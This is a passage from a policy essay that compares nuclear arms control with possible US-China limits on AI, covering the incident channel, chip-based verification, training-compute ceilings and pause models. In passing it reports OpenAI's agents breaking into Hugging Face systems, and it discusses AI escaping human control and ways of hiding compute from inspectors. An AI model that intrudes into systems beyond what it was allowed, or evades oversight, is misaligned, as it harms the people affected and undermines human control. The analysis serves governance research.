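Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and they have no verification or enforcement. At best, she thinks, they could make each side more transparent to the other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

She is right about September. The understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen, two weeks after her article appeared, is a little different because it would restrict what each side's forces may do. But it has no published text, and neither government could easily tell from outside whether a person had approved an attack by the other. In practice it is a statement of intent, like the 2024 one about nuclear weapons.

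| Recent step | Nearest equivalent in 1963 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 statement on nuclear decisions | Kennedy's promise not to test in the atmosphere first | The Soviet Union could see whether Kennedy kept his promise |
| AI incident channel | Hotline | The hotline agreement specified the equipment and each side's duties |
| AI dialogue | Test ban talks in Moscow | The Moscow negotiators had a draft limit to discuss |
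| Shenzhen understanding | Limited Test Ban Treaty | The treaty had a text, and each side could detect violations |
| Tighter chip controls | Kennedy's promise to keep testing underground | Kennedy's promise did not try to hold the Soviet Union back |

The AI incident channel is the closest match to the nuclear hotline. Like the hotline, it followed an alarm within months and leaves both sides free to compete, and neither would gain much by cheating. But the hotline was in service ten weeks after the two governments signed the memorandum creating it. More than six weeks after the Washington summit, Bessent still described the AI channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

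The greater difference is who knows what has happened. The 1963 hotline connected two leaders whose own forces held all the weapons in question. Most AI systems belong to private companies, so a government can warn its rival about an incident only if a company has noticed it and reported it. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the Australian government had to wait until September to hear about a breach in June, the Chinese government might have waited at least as long. The channel will help little in a fast-moving incident unless both governments also require their companies to report quickly.

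A government may also hesitate to use it. Reporting an incident means admitting that one of its companies lost control of a system, and may reveal what that system can do. American officials resented Brezhnev's letter about the false warning of 1979, even though the false warning was already public. They would probably find it even harder to volunteer news of a secret failure.

### Do the two governments fear the same thing?

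Chinese and American officials both talk about keeping AI under human control, but they seem to have different dangers in mind. Xi has spoken of safety risks and of preventing "misuse and abuse". In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay from Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

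Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Bessent takes the risks more seriously, but those he names mostly involve China. He has said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he has warned about attackers using Chinese models. The American warnings that most resemble the Qiushi essay come from people like Amodei, who do not speak for the government.

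An essay in a party journal is weak evidence of what Xi himself fears. On the day he met Trump, he also called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other countries to use more AI in industry. Lonergan adds that the Chinese government sees AI partly as a threat to the party's own rule, a danger the United States does not share. Each government's position also suits its place in the race. The country that is behind has reason to stress AI's dangers because doing so might slow the leader, and the leader has reason to play them down.

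The two governments share some interests. Neither would want a machine to start a war between them, and analysts told ABC News that terrorists using AI could endanger both countries. One of the analysts, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but would not take "aggressive action together" because they valued AI too highly as a way to compete.

Kennedy and Khrushchev had more in common than this, because in October 1962 they were writing to each other about the same events and both feared losing control of them. Suppose that a Chinese company's AI agents broke into American systems as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might consider the break-in an accident while American officials took it for an attack. A message through the new channel could clear this up, as Johnson's message about the *Liberty* did in 1967, but only if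 the Chinese government knew about the break-in and the Americans believed its explanation.

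## Do the conditions that allowed nuclear restraint hold for AI?

Nuclear rivals accepted limits when their leaders saw a danger as shared, could check on each other without exposing too much, and could make their own side comply. They also usually gave up little. Each of these conditions holds only partly for AI. The two governments disagree about how large the danger is. Inspectors could count the chips that AI needs, but much of the progress now comes from better methods, which are easier to hide. A limit on what AI can do would also restrict the capabilities the two countries are competing over.

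### Is the danger shared?

No government gains if its rival's most powerful AI escapes human control, because such a system could copy itself across borders like a computer virus. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in a race to build AI far more capable than people: a country might lose the race, the race might lead to war, or humans might lose control of AI, which would hurt the winner as much as the loser. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that leading figures in AI from both countries have signed a statement ranking the risks of AI with nuclear war.

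But this argument covers only disasters large enough to cross borders. American officials might welcome an accident that crippled one Chinese company. Experts also disagree about the larger danger from AI, whereas nobody in 1962 doubted that hydrogen bombs would explode. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

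Leaders who recognize the danger may still prefer it to losing. During the Cold War, some Americans said "better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang fear that officials in an AI race will reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the earlier example, where a lead was worth one point, a risk just above 1 percent was enough to make joint restraint stable. If leaders thought a lead in AI was worth 20 points, the risk would have to exceed 20 percent.

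The victims of an AI accident may also mistake it for an attack. The close calls that leaders blamed on the enemy did not quickly lead to limits, so such a mistake could leave the two governments further from agreement.

### Could forecasts replace a close call?

Leaders learned about the danger of nuclear winter from calculations, and they might learn about the dangers of AI from forecasts in a similar way. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Events will test predictions like this within a few years, whereas only a nuclear war could have fully tested nuclear winter. If forecasters are right about the next two years, leaders may take their predictions for the following five more seriously.

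However, even if AI becomes as capable as forecast, that does not show that people will lose control of it. Estimates of that risk are mostly judgements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause agreed by the United States and China, assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25 percent. With nuclear winter, physicists could at least break the process into steps and measure some of them.

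A forecast that AI will soon improve itself makes AI seem more valuable as well as more dangerous. Nuclear winter, by contrast, made nuclear weapons seem less useful, since an attacker's own harvests might fail. Even so, Reagan and Weinberger accepted that nuclear winter was possible and used it to argue for missile defence. An official who believes Clark's forecast could just as easily conclude that the United States must build such AI first. So forecasts will probably help officials prepare a limit more than they will persuade leaders to accept one.

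### Waiting for a disaster

If forecasts are not enough to persuade governments, they could wait for a disaster that nobody can dismiss. Waiting could help them avoid a premature limit that forbids the wrong thing, and visible harm moves voters in a way that statistics do not, as nuclear fallout did in the 1950s. A disaster that killed hundreds of people and was clearly caused by a loss of control over AI might persuade both governments within weeks.

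Waiting for a disaster to prompt limits works only if a recoverable disaster comes before an irreversible one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 10 percent chance of a frightening but recoverable disaster and a 2 percent chance of an irreversible one. Many nuclear close calls led to no limits, so suppose also that only one in three recoverable disasters leads to a limit. Disasters that produce a limit then occur at a rate of about 3.3 percent a year, and the chance that one comes before an irreversible disaster is 3.3 / (3.3 + 2), or about 63 percent. If more capable systems raised the irreversible risk to 10 percent a year, that chance would fall to 25 percent, so waiting looks worse the faster AI improves.

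Even a recoverable disaster might make states race harder. An AI system that accidentally shut down a country's power grid would show what such a weapon could do, whereas Chernobyl gave no one a reason to want an exploding reactor. Rendall and colleagues note that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless computing, but think an attack would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The two countries might also already fight over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

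It is therefore sensible to prepare for a disaster rather than wait passively for one. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban treaty in ten days, partly because they already had a draft. Officials who had to write an AI limit from scratch after a disaster would take much longer, and fear may fade before they finish.

### What inspectors could see and count

Developers build an AI model in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialized chips. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Clark and Marina Favaro write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". They add that the incentive to cheat is enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

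The chips themselves are harder to conceal. A few companies make all the advanced ones, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an international agreement, cites an analysis showing that outsiders can detect a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. This is a single study, and few people have examined how well a government could hide such a site. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if governments concentrate on chips and prepare early.

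Several recent proposals focus first on chips. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then pause AI development in 2035 and resume in 2040. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every use of their chips so that auditors can tell how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) goes beyond chips and lists 28 ways to check a ban on some kinds of AI research. One is to station auditors inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978.

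In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes measuring the models instead, by tracking their pretraining loss, which is how badly they predict text they have not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers would agree on a series of loss levels, and none would go below a level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

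| Proposal | What it would restrain | How others would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | All of the most advanced development, for five years | Chip counts, audited data centres and open research | Both sides must trust the checks for years |
| Dean and Larsen | The share of computing power spent on better models | Company logs and outside auditors | Companies can disguise research as something else |
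| Scher | Research that would make AI more capable | Whistleblowers, auditors, code review and intelligence | Small experiments are almost impossible to find |
| Pachocki | How far pretraining can go | A shared measurement | It misses the later stages of training |

### When better methods replace chips

Counting chips is less useful if developers need fewer of them. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and calls this bad news for agreements that rely on counting chips. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

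A hidden site just too small for the known methods to detect could train a model as large as most of Anthropic's in under a year, if its owners knew how. With 10,000 H100s, each managing 400 trillion operations a second (a plausible rate in practice), it would carry out the necessary 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months.

Developing the methods for building AI models takes even less hardware. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop. Most people don't own that many, but no known technique could find every cluster of that size in the world.

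Measuring pretraining does not solve the problem either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by practising tasks and getting feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

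The best reply is that some new methods work well only with a great deal of computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of an improvement that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If many improvements are like this, a limit on computing power would also reduce the gains from better methods. Researchers would need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and these are easier to detect. But Davidson thinks the effect would do little to slow AI that improves its own software. A limit on chips would probably slow progress for a few years, becoming less effective each year.

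### What inspectors would learn

Khrushchev refused inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how weak the Soviet Union was. AI companies have the opposite problem, because inspectors might learn how to copy their success. When METR's evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had invited METR and wanted the public to trust its findings. Inspectors from a Chinese agency would see much less, unless the two sides could design a check that revealed very little.

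*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same outside. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, say that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will turn out to be harmful.

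They are right about the behaviour of AI systems, but an agreement could limit two simpler quantities, the number of chips in a building and how long they have worked on one task. These totals reveal little about what makes a model good, so inspecting only them would be closer to using the neutron detector than to doing what METR's researchers do. However, inspectors couldn't tell from the totals whether a company had found a better method.

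### What would each side give up?

The test ban let both countries keep designing warheads. Dean and Larsen's proposal has a similar attraction, because a company that did less research could use its chips to serve customers. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's computing power used for research to make AI more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, and more than half is then used to serve customers. Companies would keep competing for sales, and both countries would keep most of the economic benefit of the models they already had.

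But governments and investors care a great deal about the next model. Finke uses an estimate that the United States leads China by about seven months, so Washington might fear that even a short pause would erase its lead. Gan suggests that this fear is exaggerated. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, and the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. The percentage comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, but the mechanism is believable, and it makes a short pause less risky for the leader.

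A pause that freezes both sides has the opposite problem, because it keeps the leader in front. The Baruch Plan of 1946, proposed when only the United States had the bomb, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, which gave Khrushchev room to catch up. China would find a similar AI limit easier to accept than a freeze, but it would be harder to get the United States to agree.

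China may also want superintelligence less than Americans assume. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people linked to the United States, many of them in the technology industry. If so, China would lose little by agreeing not to race. But Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects China to refuse a pause and thinks its interest in safeguards is mostly a way to reduce the American lead. These views imply different reactions to the same offer, which neither government has made.

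### Who would have to agree?

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. Governments can still limit what those companies do, because companies have to obey the law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. An administration that can do that can also restrict a training run. The Trump administration currently doesn't want to, since Trump has promised to block regulation that would stifle AI.

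The number of important parties is also still small. A 2020 study counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, but very few of them could afford the largest training runs. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. Fewer parties would have to agree than for a worldwide ban, though the number grows as better methods reduce the cost of entry.

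Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download, copy and change. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel, and a government that regretted a release could not recall it. A limit on new training would still cover future open-weight models, because developers must train them before release. It would not affect models already released, which users can improve on hardware too small to monitor.

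### Too little time?

The limited test ban took almost five years from the opening of talks in Geneva, and the INF Treaty took six from Reagan's first offer. AI rivals may not have that long. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Negotiators might spend a year defining a dangerous level of capability and find that several companies had already passed it. They would also struggle to define it, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model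 capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Rapid growth in computing power is a problem even after the two sides agree to pause. In Gan's model, both countries keep buying chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later has more chips to use. At the start of the pause, a secret programme in the country that is behind would need twelve months to catch up with the other side. After two years, it would need less than six. The other country therefore has less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months, or 32 if it costs half as much, while Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

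These dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which would make an agreement even harder. But the general point seems right. Growth in chips shortens the time, so a pause would last longer if it also limited how many chips each side could add. Both countries would give up more under such a limit, and it would hurt the companies that make and rent chips.

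Negotiations can go faster than the nuclear record suggests. The hotline was working ten weeks after the two sides signed the memorandum creating it, and most of the delay in limiting nuclear testing came from disputes that governments did not want to settle. Favaro and Clark say the world does not have the decades that earlier verification systems took. It may have two or three years, which would be enough for a simple limit if the technical work were finished before the politics changed.

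### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Many scholars think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. The critics in Hatz's review point out that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that AI changes faster than institutions can. Several say there is no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the world's reaction to Hiroshima. Some reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because most of the competition is over ordinary products.

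AI has had no Hiroshima, which is probably the most serious of these differences for anyone who hopes that fear will produce restraint. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what nuclear weapons did to cities without relying on a forecast. AI's wide usefulness also matters, because it makes any broad limit expensive. The test ban covered peaceful nuclear explosions in the air as well as weapons tests, but hardly anyone would have made money from the peaceful ones.

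Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that history can supply concepts and warnings even where it offers nothing to copy. This is persuasive for the warnings, since the Baruch Plan shows why a rival that is behind might reject a freeze, whether or not chips resemble uranium. The argument is less persuasive for the nuclear successes, which depended on details that AI may lack, such as debris that drifts across borders.

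The Cold War analogy could also do harm by encouraging the United States and China to act like rivals. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. Fujimoto and Benz conclude from the same history that it may be too early for AI arms control. They recommend starting with confidence-building measures, which is roughly what the two governments agreed on in September.

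### A limit as narrow as the test ban

The treaty of 1963 banned the tests that each side could detect from outside and left the others alone. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a ceiling on the largest training runs. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to the following terms:

- Nobody in either country may use more than 10^27 operations to train one model, including reinforcement learning.
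- Each government gives the other 30 days' notice of any run above 10^26 operations.
- Each declares its large data centres, and inspectors may see how many chips worked on each run and for how long, but not the code or the data.
- The agreement lapses after two years unless both renew it, and either side can leave on four months' notice.

Finke suggested the notice period. No very large data centre has so far been built in less than about four months, so a party that learned of a new rival outside the agreement would have time to respond. The other numbers are only illustrative.

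A hidden site would be of little use for breaking this limit. At the rate assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 H100s, a size that outsiders are known to be able to detect, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 operations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 290,000. Cheating inside a declared data centre would be easier, for instance by recording one large run as several small ones. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic audit would not withstand serious deception, but think that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. A company with a million H100s might then hide 60,000, enough to reach the ceiling in about 16 months. That is slow enough for the limit to be worth having, though Dean and Larsen designed the audit for companies, not for two governments that distrust each other.

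The burden would be light at first, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than a tenth of what the ceiling would allow. Few countries outside the agreement could assemble enough chips to matter. The ceiling therefore does about as well as the limited test ban did on verification, burden and the number of parties.

It does worse on its effect. Suppose that better methods made training three times as efficient each year.

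| | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| What a run at the ceiling is worth, by the first year's methods | 10^27 operations | 9 × 10^27 operations |
| Ceiling needed to keep capability at the original level | 10^27 operations | 1.1 × 10^26 operations |
| Time 10,000 hidden H100s would need to reach that ceiling | 7.9 years | About 11 months |

If the ceiling on training runs stays fixed, models will keep getting more capable beneath it, just as warheads kept improving through underground testing. If the two sides lower it to offset those gains, cheating becomes easier and compliance more burdensome. The test ban ended most fallout even though the arms race went on. A fixed ceiling has no such separate benefit, beyond providing warning of the largest runs and giving both governments some practice in inspecting each other. That practice might prove valuable, since Nye thought that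 regimes could teach rivals as well as reflect what they had learned.

The political conditions are the weakest. Trump does not accept that AI threatens humanity, so he would need another reason to sign. A month's notice of China's largest training runs might be one. Xi would have to admit inspectors to data centres that may also do military work. Neither has said anything to suggest he would agree.

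A limit on fully automated AI research would more directly address the self-improvement that worries Amodei and the employees who signed the July statement. It might require a person to choose and approve each line of research. Companies are beginning to collect the data such a rule would need. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the research AI leads, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

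To outsiders, however, research that AI does alone looks much like research that people direct, and a company could have someone approve a thousand experiments a day without reading them. Scher thinks automation could make monitoring easier in one way, since watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching employees. But AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. The rule would also slow the work that both countries most want to speed up. In these respects it resembles the comprehensive test ban that failed in 1963.
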